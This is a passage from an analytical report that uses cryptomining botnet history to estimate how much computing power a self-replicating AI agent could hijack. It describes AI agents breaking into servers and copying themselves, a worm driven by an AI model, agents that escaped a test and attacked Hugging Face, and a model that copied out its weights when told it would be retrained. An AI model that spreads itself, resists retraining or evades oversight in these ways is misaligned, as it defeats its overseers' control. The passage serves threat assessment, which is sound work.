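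If the average infection lasted one to one and a half months throughout, the operators had to replace the equivalent of their whole botnet eight to thirteen times a year. They could lose most of their machines to cleanup and keep the botnet the same size, as long as they kept infecting new ones. This may be why the 2018 sinkhole did so little lasting damage, since it cut off some existing hosts but did not stop the attacks that brought in new ones.

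The record for WannaMine is much shorter, running from 31 August 2017, the build date of a miner that CrowdStrike examined, to the versions that CrowdStrike and AhnLab described in 2019. Mikhalov's page from January 2026 is weak evidence that the worm is still spreading. It explains how WannaMine works and gives rules for detecting it, but it reports no dated infections and uses script and storage names that Cybereason published in 2018. WannaMine could still be circulating in neglected networks, since a worm can spread without its makers.

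### Machines still open to EternalBlue

The number of vulnerable machines on the internet fell sharply after 2017. *Analyzing Post-WannaCry SMB Exposure*, published a month after WannaCry by Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, counted 91,081 services vulnerable to EternalBlue out of about 2.3 million that offered SMB. It found DoublePulsar on 16,206 services, down from around 100,000 in Shodan's first scan.

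In January, Smominru had nearly six times as many hosts as the number of vulnerable machines Shodan had found the previous June. Some of the hosts had probably been infected before Shodan's scan, and the malware may already have closed their SMB ports, which would have hidden them from Shodan. Others may have been connected to the internet later. But the gap is large enough to suggest that many hosts were infected through guessed passwords or were inside networks that Shodan could not see.

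In September 2020 Rapid7 (2020) counted about 409,000 Windows machines exposing SMB to the internet, roughly half the number it had found in 2017. About 298,000 were servers and 110,000 were desktop PCs. Many had probably received Microsoft's patch, so the number that EternalBlue could still infect was lower.

The SANS Internet Storm Center looked directly at vulnerable machines in about 2022, when the flaw was five years old. It concluded that thousands were still vulnerable, even if half of those its source had detected were excluded. The number has probably fallen since then as owners have retired old computers.

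Internet scans miss the machines behind company firewalls, which may be the ones that matter most. Dark Reading's *EternalBlue Longevity Underscores Patching Problem* quoted a researcher who said that the exploit might no longer work well on internet-facing servers but still did once an attacker was inside a network. He estimated that fewer than a million systems were vulnerable. MyKings did not depend on the flaw. Darktrace followed a database server in 2023, and the attackers may have got in by guessing its password.

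### Retadup: malware that deleted itself

Avast and the French police did much better against Retadup, another worm that mined Monero on Windows machines, mostly in Latin America. According to TechSpot's *Avast and French police stop cryptomining worm, disinfect 850,000 computers*, they removed it from more than 850,000 computers between 2 July and 19 August 2019. The owners did not have to do anything. NDTV reported that the French police unit called the operation a "world-first".

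Retadup spread through connected drives, such as USB sticks, rather than through EternalBlue. It copied itself to these drives and added shortcuts that looked like the folders already there. Opening one of these shortcuts on another computer infected it. Avast's *Putting an end to Retadup* explains that each infected computer then regularly contacted a command server to send some information about itself and fetch instructions.

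Avast began watching the worm closely in March 2019 and found a design flaw in this exchange. A particular reply from the server would make the malware delete itself, so whoever controlled the server could clean every host that contacted it. Defenders who take over a command server can often send a removal program through the channel the criminals use to install software, but Avast stressed that its method did not make the victims' computers run any extra code.

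Avast still needed the server, and most of Retadup's servers were in France. *La cybergendarmerie* (2020), an article from the French seaside town of Fort-Mahon-Plage, says the server controlling the botnet had regularly moved from country to country and happened to be in France at the time. Two years earlier, according to the article, the colonel in charge of the Gendarmerie's C3N police unit had asked antivirus companies at a conference to work with the unit when they found a botnet. Avast remembered this and contacted the Gendarmerie at the end of March.

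The police needed a prosecutor's approval, which took until July. In the meantime they got a copy of the server's disk from the hosting company. Avast studied the parts that held no personal information about victims and tested the removal on its own machines. Both had to work secretly because Avast feared that if the operators realised they were about to lose the botnet, they would install ransomware on hundreds of thousands of computers to make some last money.

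In July the police replaced the criminals' server with one that sent a reply telling the malware to delete itself. Several thousand infected computers contacted it in the first second. The Federal Bureau of Investigation took down the servers in the United States, and by 8 July the operators had lost control. The infected computers also stopped mining, because they got their mining work from the same servers.

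The figure of 850,000 is a count over seven weeks, but it is more reliable than most of the counts for Smominru. Retadup identified each computer by a code based on its hard disk's serial number, so a computer whose network address changed did not appear twice. The total probably includes computers that were switched off on 2 July, and others that were infected later and cleaned as soon as they contacted the new server. The botnet had not been very profitable for its size. One of its payment addresses received 53.72 XMR, worth about $4,200, in nearly a month, although the operators may have used other pools.

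Nobody had been arrested when TechSpot reported the operation, so the operators were still free to write another worm, though they could no longer use the old one.

An ordinary sinkhole achieves less. In 2020 researchers used one against VictoryGate, a Monero botnet that also spread through USB drives. Security Affairs' *Previously undetected VictoryGate Botnet already infected 35,000 devices* reports that about 2,000 devices were mining at any time of day, on average. The researchers expected infected drives to keep circulating and infecting new computers.

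### Whether the same method could have worked against MyKings

Avast's method depended on a flaw in Retadup, and no company that analysed MyKings described a similar one. A cruder method looks technically possible, because MyKings hosts regularly downloaded and ran scripts from the operators' servers, in some cases every three hours. Police who controlled those servers could have sent out a script that removed the malware.

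This would have meant running new code on other people's computers, which Avast's plan had avoided. A prosecutor might have been much slower to approve it, particularly because the victims included medical firms and universities in several countries. Removing the bootkit would also have meant rewriting the code that starts the computer, and a mistake could have left a server unable to start.

In 2019 the police would also have had to seize more than 20 servers in at least three countries at about the same time, because any server left running could have reinstalled the malware. The best opportunity came in 2020, when almost all the download domains led to a single network address. Even then, the police would have needed to seize the domain names as well as the server, or the operators could have pointed the names to another server, as they seem to have done in January 2018.

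MyKings might have returned even after a successful removal. Computers that caught Retadup after 2 July contacted the police server, which removed the malware. But MyKings' operators attacked computers directly from their own machines, so they could have returned with a new version that used new servers. They were used to starting afresh. Harpaz found that none of the servers or files in the 2019 attacks matched those that researchers had published before. Cleaned machines would still have had the same missing patches and weak passwords.

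The police would also have had to choose whether to leave MyKings' port blocks in place. The blocks stopped owners from sharing files, but removing them would have reopened unpatched machines to EternalBlue.

Seizing MyKings' servers in 2020 could probably have removed it from tens of thousands of machines. To prevent reinfection, the police would also have had to arrest the operators, or the machines' owners would have had to install the patch and change their passwords.

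## How much computing power the machines add up to

Most of the machines Smominru infected were small servers with one to four processor cores, according to the attackers' logs that Harpaz examined in 2019. Each core can run a separate task. More than 200 machines had over eight cores, and one had 32.

These larger machines add little to the total. If 200 of them had 32 cores each, they would have 6,400 cores, compared with 180,000 for 90,000 machines with two cores each.

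The reports don't list the hosts' processor models or memory sizes, so any estimate of their computing power depends on assumptions. The best clue is that 85 percent of the hosts ran Windows 7 or Windows Server 2008. Most of those machines probably had processors from about 2008 to 2013.

### From processor cores to AI chips

AI programs consist mostly of additions and multiplications of numbers with fractional parts. Engineers measure a chip's speed by how many of these calculations it can do per second. For a botnet, the total is:

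calculations per second = hosts × share at work × cores per host × clock cycles per second × calculations per cycle

The last factor depends on the processor's age. An Intel Nehalem core, from 2008, can do at most 8 calculations per cycle on 32-bit numbers. A Sandy Bridge core, from 2011, can do 16, and a Haswell core, from 2013, can do 32. Windows 7 could use the instructions needed for the higher rates only after its first service pack, so even newer processors may have run at the lower rate on badly neglected PCs.

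The low estimate assumes two Nehalem cores per host at 2.5 billion cycles per second. One of the botnet's miners required at least two cores. The high estimate assumes four Haswell cores per host at 3 billion cycles per second.

In the low estimate for January 2018, 8 percent of the 526,000 hosts were mining, because as few as 40,000 average processors could have earned the mining payments. In the high estimate, every host mined at full capacity all day. In the low estimate for 2020, half of the 40,000 hosts were mining. The share is larger because those hosts were counted at one time, so the count should include fewer machines that had already stopped mining.

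The comparison chip is Nvidia's B200, which is common in AI data centres. It can do about 2,250 trillion calculations per second on 16-bit numbers but only about 80 trillion on 32-bit numbers. AI programs mostly use 16 bits or fewer, since models work almost as well with less precise numbers. The old processors have no fast 16-bit mode and would have to do this work at their 32-bit speed, so the fairer comparison for AI uses the B200's 16-bit speed.

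Everything in the table is arithmetic from these assumptions, not a measurement.

| | 526,000 hosts, low | 526,000 hosts, high | 40,000 hosts, low | 40,000 hosts, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share at work (assumed) | 8% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Cores per host (assumed) | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 32-bit calculations per core per second (assumed) | 20 billion | 96 billion | 20 billion | 96 billion |
| Total per second | 1.7 quadrillion | 202 quadrillion | 0.8 quadrillion | 15 quadrillion |
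| Equivalent in B200 chips, hosts at 32 bits and chip at 16 | 0.7 | 90 | 0.4 | 7 |
| Equivalent in B200 chips, both at 32 bits | 21 | 2,500 | 10 | 190 |

For AI work, half a million infected computers were equivalent to between one and 90 B200 chips. Newer chips are faster, so fewer would be needed to provide the same computing power.

The high estimate for January 2018 is almost certainly too high. The payments suggest that the botnet did at most the work of about 120,000 average processors, or 23 percent of an average processor per host. Taking 23 percent of the high estimate gives about 46 quadrillion calculations per second, or about 20 chips. The low estimate is probably too low, because it assumes both slow processors and a small share at work. Slow processors may be one reason the hosts mined so little, so the estimate may count their effect twice.

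Graphics cards could add to Smominru's computing power. Szappanos found that several of the botnet's miners could use them, and Proofpoint listed a file that it thought might be for Nvidia cards. The botnet's mining speed limits how many there could have been. A mid-range gaming card of the time could make perhaps 300 attempts per second at Monero's puzzle, so even if the processors did no mining, about 22,000 cards would account for all of Smominru's 6.5 million attempts per second. At 1.3 trillion calculations per second each, those cards would together match about a dozen B200s.

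### Why mining power is not AI power

For comparison, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) describe in *Agora* how volunteers trained a language model with 8.6 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) over the internet in 40 days. The run took about 3.08 × 10²² calculations. In theory, 526,000 hosts could do that many in under two days on the high estimate and in about seven months on the low one.

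In practice they almost certainly couldn't do it at all. Mining suits a botnet because every attempt at the puzzle is independent. If an owner switches off a host, the pool loses only that host's attempts, and a thousand slow machines can make as many attempts as one machine a thousand times faster.

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Computing each token uses the model's weights, all of them in the simplest designs. The weights must be in memory, because reading them from an old disk for every token would take far too long. Each token also depends on the ones before it, so a thousand slow machines can't write one text a thousand times faster, although each could write a separate text.

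The chips don't reach their maximum speed either. Avraham and colleagues report that the volunteers' run processed 170,000 tokens per second, or 4.2 for every trillion calculations the hardware could in theory have done, which implies a maximum of about 40 quadrillion calculations per second. The run averaged about 9 quadrillion, less than a quarter of the maximum. About 105 machines with graphics cards therefore had roughly as much theoretical power as half a million Smominru hosts with 23 percent of them at work.

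### What one host could run

A model's memory needs depend on its number of parameters. Developers can store each parameter in 4 bits, or half a byte, with a modest loss of quality. Covenant-72B, an open-weight model that anyone can download, has 72 billion parameters and needs at least 36 gigabytes (GB) at 4 bits, or 144 GB at 16 bits. The largest open-weight models need far more. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, from 2025, has about a trillion parameters and needs about 500 GB at 4 bits.

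A typical Windows 7 PC or small server probably had 4 to 8 GB of memory, and Windows was using part of it, so neither of these models would fit. A model with 8 billion parameters needs about 4 GB and might fit on the hosts with more memory. A model with 1 billion parameters would fit on nearly all of them.

No one seems to have published tests of such models on processors this old, but two limits on their speed are easy to calculate. To write one token, the computer has to read all the weights from memory once and do about two calculations per parameter.

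| Limit for a model with 8 billion parameters (arithmetic) | Low host | High host |
|---|---|---|
| Reading 4 GB of weights, at 10 or 25 GB per second (assumed) | 2.5 tokens per second | 6 tokens per second |
| Doing 16 billion calculations | 2.5 tokens per second | 24 tokens per second |

The slower of the two limits applies, so an old host could generate at most 2.5 to 6 tokens per second. Berenbaum and Venkatachalam (2026), in *Pre-Compiled Pipeline Shards for Distributed LLM Inference on Intel AI PC Fleets*, measured about 24 tokens per second for a model of this size on the integrated graphics processor of one modern Intel PC.

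Six tokens per second is about as fast as a person reads, but writing the answer is the quicker part. The model must first process its prompt, which also takes about 16 billion calculations per token. At their theoretical top speeds, the high host would need nearly a minute and a half to process a 1,500-word prompt (about 2,000 tokens), and the low host would need 13 minutes. An AI agent that has to read web pages and program files before each step would spend most of its time waiting.

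A model with one billion parameters would run about eight times faster than one with eight billion, at up to 20 tokens per second on the low host, but it would be much less capable.

### Splitting a model between hosts

A model too big for one computer can run on several if each holds some of its layers, the stages that every token passes through in turn. Each computer does its part of the calculation and sends the result to the next, and the last one produces the token. Berenbaum and Venkatachalam ran a model of 70 billion parameters this way. One of their PCs, with 16 GB or more of memory, could not hold the model, but four together could, and they answered a single user at conversational speed.

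In the smaller test model, each step between computers sends only about 16 kilobytes per token. The delay matters more, because every token has to make the whole trip before the next one can start. Over a simulated internet connection with a delay of 100 milliseconds per step, the plain version of the system was too slow for conversation. To get around this, a small model on the first PC guessed several tokens ahead, so the large model could check all the guesses in one trip.

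If each botnet host had 4 GB of memory to spare, Covenant-72B would need at least nine of them. Internet delays of 100 milliseconds per step would add about 0.9 seconds to each token. Reading from the hosts' slow memory would take even longer, because together they would have to read 36 GB for every token. That takes 1.4 seconds at 25 GB per second and 3.6 seconds at 10 GB per second. A 500-word answer would take at least 25 to 50 minutes over the internet, and 16 to 40 minutes if all nine hosts were in the same office.

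Systems built for this purpose are not much faster, even with graphics cards. Petals, the best-known system for running models across volunteers' computers, generated about one token per second with a 176-billion-parameter model. *Optimizing Resource Allocation for Geographically-Distributed Inference by Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Petals averaged 4.6 to 6.3 seconds per token over simulated long-distance connections.

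Newer systems are faster. *Parallax* (2025) describes running models of up to tens of billions of parameters on volunteers' graphics cards, with shorter delays and more output than earlier systems. BloomBee, described in *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization* (2026), produced up to 1.76 times as much text as competing systems by reducing the traffic between machines. Its developers still call communication the major bottleneck and designed it for work that can wait rather than for quick replies.

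A botnet would also have problems that volunteers don't. If each host dropped out once a day, for example because its owner switched it off, a chain of nine hosts would break every two hours and 40 minutes on average. Many hosts are behind firewalls that refuse incoming connections, so they couldn't pass results directly to each other.

The best place to split a model would be inside one organisation, where connections are fast and infected machines can often reach one another. The largest such group Harpaz found was the 65 infected computers at the Italian healthcare provider. If each had 4 GB to spare, together they could have held seven copies of Covenant-72B, but only about half of Kimi K2. Most networks had far fewer infected machines.

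### Training over the internet

Training a model is harder than running one, because every machine's work changes the weights and the machines have to keep their copies of the weights synchronized. Chips inside a data-centre server exchange hundreds of gigabytes per second, while home connections carry a few hundred megabits per second, thousands of times less. Avraham and colleagues estimate that with ordinary methods one exchange over a home connection would take tens of minutes, while a whole training step in a data centre takes less than a second.

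To reduce traffic, their system, Agora, split the model into seven stages and compressed the data passing between them about a hundredfold. Machines holding the same stage also averaged only a random 5 percent of their weights, once every 20 steps, and kept training in the meantime. The run was 63 percent as efficient as training on Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips, even though volunteers joined 669 times and left 607 times.

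A botnet's machines would also come and go, and Agora shows that training can continue despite this. *Go With The Flow* (Blagoev, Cox and colleagues, 2025) cut training time by up to 45 percent in tests where machines often left, by finding better routes for the data between the remaining machines.

Agora's volunteers needed a graphics card with at least 24 GB of memory, 80 GB of RAM, a 200-megabit-per-second connection and a network delay of no more than 80 milliseconds. Tests at 50 and 100 megabits per second had more failures. Hardly any Smominru host would have qualified, even with a fast enough connection.

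Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) used much more powerful machines in *Covenant-72B*. Each participant had at least eight B200 chips and trained a complete copy of the model for 20 minutes at a time. The participants then spent 70 seconds exchanging their changes over ordinary internet connections, after compressing them by a factor of more than 146. The chips were therefore working 94.5 percent of the time.

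An average of about 17 participants contributed to each round, so at least 135 B200s were in use. That is more computing power than the high estimate for all 526,000 Smominru hosts. The resulting model scored about as well on standard tests as Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, released in 2023.

Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs*, tried to reduce the memory each machine needs by dividing the model into many parts, called experts, and having each machine train only some of them. They trained a 2-billion-parameter model on 16 separate graphics cards, but each card still had 48 GB of memory.

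Someone could in principle cut a model into much thinner slices to suit old PCs. Standard training methods keep about 16 bytes in memory for each parameter, so a model of Agora's size would need at least 35 hosts with 4 GB of free memory. Every batch of training text would have to cross all the connections between them twice, forwards and then backwards. According to *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (2026), a survey of training on small devices, most existing systems deal with only one problem at a time, such as splitting the data or splitting the model, whereas a botnet of old PCs would have to solve all of them at once.

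### What the hosts could and could not do

The hosts could do AI work that, like mining, divides into many small, separate jobs. Each could run a model with about a billion parameters to sort documents, translate short texts or write simple messages. If 20,000 hosts each wrote 10 tokens per second, half the theoretical limit for the low host, they would produce about 13 billion words a day. The text would be useful for spam, but nearly all of it would be poorly written.

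Better hosts could run a model with 8 billion parameters, but so slowly that it would suit only jobs that can wait for hours. A group of infected machines in one office might run a model the size of Covenant-72B at a few seconds per token. Conversation, long tasks that require a lot of reading, and training a large model all seem out of reach.

A single server with eight B200s can do 18 quadrillion 16-bit calculations per second, more than the high estimate for 40,000 hosts. It could also hold all of Kimi K2 in its chips' own memory. Anyone who wanted stolen computing power for a capable AI model would gain more from breaking into one such server than from keeping control of Smominru.

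## What the botnets suggest about an AI agent that copies itself

A self-propagating agent is an AI system that copies itself to other machines and runs there without its developers' permission. The old PCs and small servers in Smominru could not have run a capable one. A capable agent would need servers with AI chips, which it could rent or hijack, as the miners hijacked PCs.

### From a threat model to tests

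METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, described "rogue replication" as a distinct threat in November 2024. According to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), METR meant autonomous agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown.

AI companies have since given replication less weight in their safety rules. Anthropic's policy originally listed autonomous replication among the abilities that would trigger stricter safeguards. The company downgraded it to a checkpoint in 2024 and dropped it from those triggers in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category, so it no longer delays a model's release. Over the same period, models became much better at replicating autonomously.

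The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures the skills an AI agent would need to copy itself with a set of 20 tests called RepliBench. They cover obtaining a model's weights, obtaining computing power, installing a copy and keeping it running. Some tasks involve passing a financial company's identity checks or renting a cloud provider's machines. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, covers 11 of the tests. On these, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 percent of the time.

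AISI still thought these models unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions. The tests are simplified, and a real agent would have to complete every step in sequence without anyone noticing. The models were best at getting money and computing power. They were worst at installing copies and keeping access to the machines, both of which MyKings' operators did very well.

Air and colleagues at Palisade Research tested the whole sequence in May 2026 by telling an agent to break into a server, copy an AI model onto it and start the model there. Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models copied themselves. Claude and GPT models run only on their developers' servers and have no access to their own weights, so they copied a Qwen model instead.

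| Model that carried out the attack | Released | Working copies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 2 of 36 runs (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 6 of 37 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0 of 47 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 12 of 36 (33%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Not stated | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Not stated | 16 of 48 (33%) |

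The table leaves out runs in which the model refused, including 77 of 124 runs for the larger Qwen model. In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B started on a server in Canada and copied itself in turn to servers in the United States, Finland and India. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and nobody intervened after the first instruction.

The servers were easy targets because each had one simple flaw and no defences, and the researchers told the agent where to find it. The results are therefore stronger evidence that the agent can copy itself than that it can break into real companies.

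### A figure of 13,000 copies

Palisade also published a simulator that projects its test results forward. According to the website Live in the Future, the simulator gives 13,000 copies within 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 under ideal conditions. Palisade presents this as an upper bound, not a forecast.

A short calculation comes close to the same number. Air and colleagues found that one copy takes 30 to 60 minutes. If every copy makes one attempt every 45 minutes, there are 16 rounds in 12 hours. If 81 percent of attempts succeed, the number of copies grows by a factor of 1.81 each round, so one copy becomes about 13,300 (1.81^16).

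This assumes that every copy is as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6. But in the tests Claude installed Qwen, so each new copy would have Qwen's abilities. The same calculation gives about 16 copies at Qwen3.5-122B-A10B's 19 percent, and about 96 at Qwen3.6-27B's 33 percent. An agent would need a copy of Claude's own weights, or an open-weight model as good as Claude, to get anywhere near 13,000, along with a supply of easy targets that never ran out.

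### An AI worm on a test network

Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, ran an experiment closer to the mining botnets. They built a worm directed by an AI model and released it on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines that imitated a company's network. The model was an open-weight one from 2025 that fits on a single A100, an Nvidia data-centre chip with 80 GB of memory. The researchers gave every machine at least one weakness, and one of the weaknesses they used was the flaw that EternalBlue exploits.

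Over 15 runs of seven days each, the AI worm gained administrator control of 23.1 machines on average and copied itself to 20.4 of them, or 62 percent of the network. Only 44 percent of break-in attempts succeeded, but the copies kept trying until something worked. Smominru's worm seems to have infected a much smaller share of the networks it entered. The comparison favors the AI worm because every machine on its test network had a known weakness, which is not true of any real company.

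Only five of the 33 machines were meant to have AI chips. A copy on any other machine sent its questions to a model running elsewhere and acted on the answers. In the main runs, the researchers supplied the model from a shared pool of chips, so they tested separately whether the worm could set up the model on a hijacked machine that had its own AI chip. It succeeded in 22 of 32 attempts.

Old PCs could therefore be useful to an agent even though they can't run its model. A Smominru host with 4 GB of memory could follow instructions from a better machine to attack others on its network. Such a botnet might have a few hundred servers that run the model and many thousands of PCs that only help it spread, so its host count would be an even worse guide to its computing power than Smominru's was.

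### The Hugging Face incident

The largest real incident so far involved agents that already had computers to run on. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a test of hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the main aim was to understand how the test's scoring worked.

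OpenAI had started these agents, so 1,200 is not a count of copies agents made on hijacked machines. The incident is better evidence about how long an intrusion lasts at a company with good engineers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. By comparison, MyKings was present for at least 16 months on the network of the electronics company that Trend Micro investigated.

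Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* quotes AISI as saying that there was "not yet evidence" of models spontaneously trying to spread. Air and colleagues cite experiments in which models did try to copy themselves. In one, Claude 3 Opus was trained on documents that said its developers would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. It then copied out its weights in 35 to 80 percent of trials, compared with 0.5 percent without that training. The researchers had set up the situation to provoke such behaviour. A criminal could also tell an agent to spread, as the miners' operators programmed their worms to do.

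### Hijacked machines and rented ones

The mining botnets used computing power to earn money. An agent could instead use money to rent computing power, and Smominru's income would have paid for more of it than its infected hosts could provide.

In January 2018 Smominru earned about $8,500 a day. At 2026 prices, which Air and colleagues put at $1 to $2 an hour for an Nvidia A100 chip, that would rent about 180 to 350 A100s. Each A100 does about 312 trillion 16-bit calculations per second, so together they would match 25 to 50 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips. Smominru's own hosts were probably equivalent to about 20 B200s. By late 2019 Smominru earned $300 a day, which would rent only 6 to 12 A100s at the same prices.

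Theft would have paid for far more GPUs. The $24.7 million that Avast linked to the botnet would rent 1,400 to 2,800 A100s for a year, and a quarter of it would rent several hundred.

An agent that rents a machine also doesn't need to find a flaw in it or hide from the owner, and nobody cleans the machine as long as the agent pays the bill. But the agent has to open an account, perhaps pass an identity check, and keep paying. A suspicious provider could close the account and stop every copy running on it at once. The agent would probably take longer to recover from this than Smominru's operators did from the ban on their payment address, because a cloud account is harder to replace than a Monero address. But it could open accounts with many providers in advance.

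AISI's results suggest that, for now, an agent is more likely to rent machines than hijack them, since models did better at obtaining money and computing power than at installing and maintaining copies. The rest of this comparison covers hijacked machines, because the botnet record has much more evidence about them.

### Why an agent might hold more than the miners did

**New flaws.** EternalBlue worked only on neglected machines, but an agent might attack through flaws that owners have not had time to patch. Guan and colleagues tested this with three flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after their model's training had ended. When given public descriptions of the flaws, the worm gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts. Two of the flaws only help an attacker who is already on the machine. The third lets an attacker in from outside, and the worm succeeded with it in 13 of 27 attempts.

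Criminals also adopted EternalBlue quickly, but they had a finished exploit, and the same group might wait years for another as good. An agent that could turn each new vulnerability warning into a working exploit would have a steady supply of them. This would help it most against well-run companies, which patch within weeks and which the miners mostly could not reach, and would add little against neglected machines, where old exploits already work.

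Smominru's operators took over almost any machine, however small, but an AI agent that copies itself would look for machines with AI chips. Criminals have already shown that this is possible.

*ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes a mining campaign against Ray, a free program that spreads AI work across many machines. Ray's developers expect users to keep it on a private network, so it lets anyone who can reach its control page run programs on those machines. Many users leave it open to the internet instead. Lumelsky and Elbaz's company, Oligo Security, found a few thousand exposed Ray servers when it first reported attacks on Ray in March 2024. By November 2025 it counted more than 230,000, though some are decoys that researchers put online to attract attackers.

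The attackers looked for Nvidia chips, particularly A100s. Some of their software skipped machines with fewer than four processors, and they later raised the minimum to eight. One hijacked cluster had 1,000 GB of memory, more than 100 times as much as a typical Smominru host. Lumelsky and Elbaz price an A100 at $3 to $4 an hour, so a day's use of one chip is worth about what 5,000 Smominru hosts earned in a day in January 2018.

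An agent would find most of these machines outside the leading AI companies. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, estimates that most of the world's AI computing power probably doesn't go to the most advanced models. MindStudio's *Ilya Sutskever Warns Rogue AI Agents Could Hijack Neocloud GPUs* reports that Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, expects the next agents that escape control to try to take over a smaller company that rents out AI chips, because such companies have limited security. He gave no estimate of how many chips an agent could get this way, but a single break-in could yield more computing power than all of Smominru.

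An agent could respond to each cleanup without waiting for a human operator. Guan and colleagues' worm sometimes rewrote its own code after a failed attack, and surviving copies could attack a cleaned machine again. Unlike Retadup, the worm had no central server for the police to seize.

Human criminals were already good at replacing lost machines and recovering from takedowns, however. MyKings' operators replaced their whole botnet several times a year, and the ShadowRay attackers recovered from takedowns within days. The ShadowRay attackers distributed their software through GitLab, a code-sharing website, which removed their account on 5 November 2025. By 10 November they were using its rival GitHub. GitHub removed that copy on 17 November, and they put up another the same day. An agent could hardly have recovered much faster. Its advantage would be in handling the separate problems of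 thousands of machines at once, where a small criminal group can only run one script on all of them.

An agent built like Guan and colleagues' worm would also have a new weak point, because its copies on ordinary PCs rely on a few machines with AI chips to run the AI model. Defenders who found and cleaned those machines could disable many other copies, at least until the copies reached another AI chip.

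### Why an agent might hold less

**Large files.** The larger Qwen model that Air and colleagues tested takes up about 119 GB, far more than a miner. Copying it would take about 16 minutes at one gigabit per second, or about two hours and 40 minutes at 100 megabits per second.

A 119 GB transfer out of one PC would stand out on an ordinary office network, but it might not on an AI server, because people who work with AI models routinely move files that large. In some of Palisade's runs, the agent instead downloaded the weights from Hugging Face's public site, which would look even more normal.

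Slow copying also would not stop an agent from spreading if suitable targets were plentiful. Air and colleagues cite a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intrusion. At 30 to 60 minutes per copy, an agent would have time in those 10 days for 240 to 480 copies, one after another. Even at a 19 percent success rate, each copy would need about five attempts, or four hours, to make one new copy.

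**Visible load.** Many owners of infected PCs noticed only that their machines were a little slow. An AI chip that costs several dollars an hour usually has someone waiting to use it, and a company may also track what it spends on the chip. Its owner would probably notice stolen computing time sooner than the owner of an old Windows 7 PC.

The ShadowRay campaign is evidence against relying on owners to notice an infection. The attackers limited their processor use to about 60 percent and hid their use of the AI chips, so Ray's display showed the chips as idle. Lumelsky and Elbaz think the operation may have been running since September 2024, 14 months before their report. Individual infections may have been shorter, but a campaign that long means many owners failed to raise the alarm.

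An agent would also face a trade-off between hiding and growing. *Contradictory tasks of rogue AI*, a forum post, argues that an escaped AI's need to hide would conflict with its need to improve itself and accumulate resources, because large training runs are easy to notice. The miners faced a milder trade-off, since using the whole processor earned more per day but made the infection easier to spot. The ShadowRay attackers left 40 percent of the processors unused to stay hidden.

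Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory would be finding reachable servers with AI chips and a weakness the agent can exploit, but they did not test this step. The botnet record supports their view. Smominru lasted for years because there were always more Windows machines to infect. Nobody knows whether there are enough vulnerable AI servers to replace the ones that owners clean.

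Fewer machines could run a more capable model. Qwen3.6-27B runs on one A100, but a model the size of Kimi K2 would need at least seven A100s in the same machine.

Guan and colleagues suggest turning their own worm into a tool that finds weaknesses and patches them before an attacker arrives. That could help a company that doesn't know which of its machines are at risk. But many of the miners' victims left known weaknesses unfixed even after a cleanup. AI tools will probably help organisations that already look after their computers, but do little for those that ignore warnings.

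### A scenario with numbers

The calculation that gave the average length of a Smominru infection also works in reverse:

machines held at one time = suitable machines infected per month × average stay in months

Ray servers are a reasonable starting point, because Lumelsky and Elbaz have counted them. Everything else in the middle case below is an assumption, except the stay:

1. 230,000 Ray servers are open to the internet.
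2. One in ten is a genuine server with an AI chip large enough for the agent's model, which makes 23,000.
3. Each month the agent infects 5 percent of these, or 1,150.
4. Each infection lasts 10 days, the median time to detection that Air and colleagues cite.

The agent would then hold about 380 machines at any one time. If each has one A100, together they equal about 53 B200s, or two to three times the computing power Smominru most likely had in January 2018. Renting the A100s would cost between $9,200 and $18,400 a day.

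The table changes one assumption at a time and then changes them all together.

| Assumption changed | Infected per month | Average stay | Machines held | Equivalent in B200 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (middle case) | 1,150 | 10 days | 380 | 53 |
| 1% of servers suitable | 115 | 10 days | 38 | 5 |
| 30% of servers suitable | 3,450 | 10 days | 1,150 | 160 |
| 1% infected each month | 230 | 10 days | 77 | 11 |
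| 20% infected each month | 4,600 | 10 days | 1,530 | 210 |
| Stay of 3 days | 1,150 | 3 days | 115 | 16 |
| Stay of 45 days | 1,150 | 45 days | 1,730 | 240 |
| All three low | 23 | 3 days | 2 | 0.3 |
| All three high | 13,800 | 45 days | 20,700 | 2,900 |

Doubling any input doubles the result, so the number of suitable machines infected per month matters most because we know least about it. It varies by a factor of 600 between the lowest and highest cases. The average stay varies by a factor of 15, from 3 to 45 days, and has some evidence behind it. Hugging Face disclosed its break-in roughly three days after the attack ended, and 45 days is the top of the range for Smominru in 2020.

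The average infection may last longer than 10 days. The 10-day figure is a median, so a few very long infections would raise the average without changing the median, and an intrusion can continue after it is detected. On the other hand, owners might clean expensive AI servers faster than ordinary ones.

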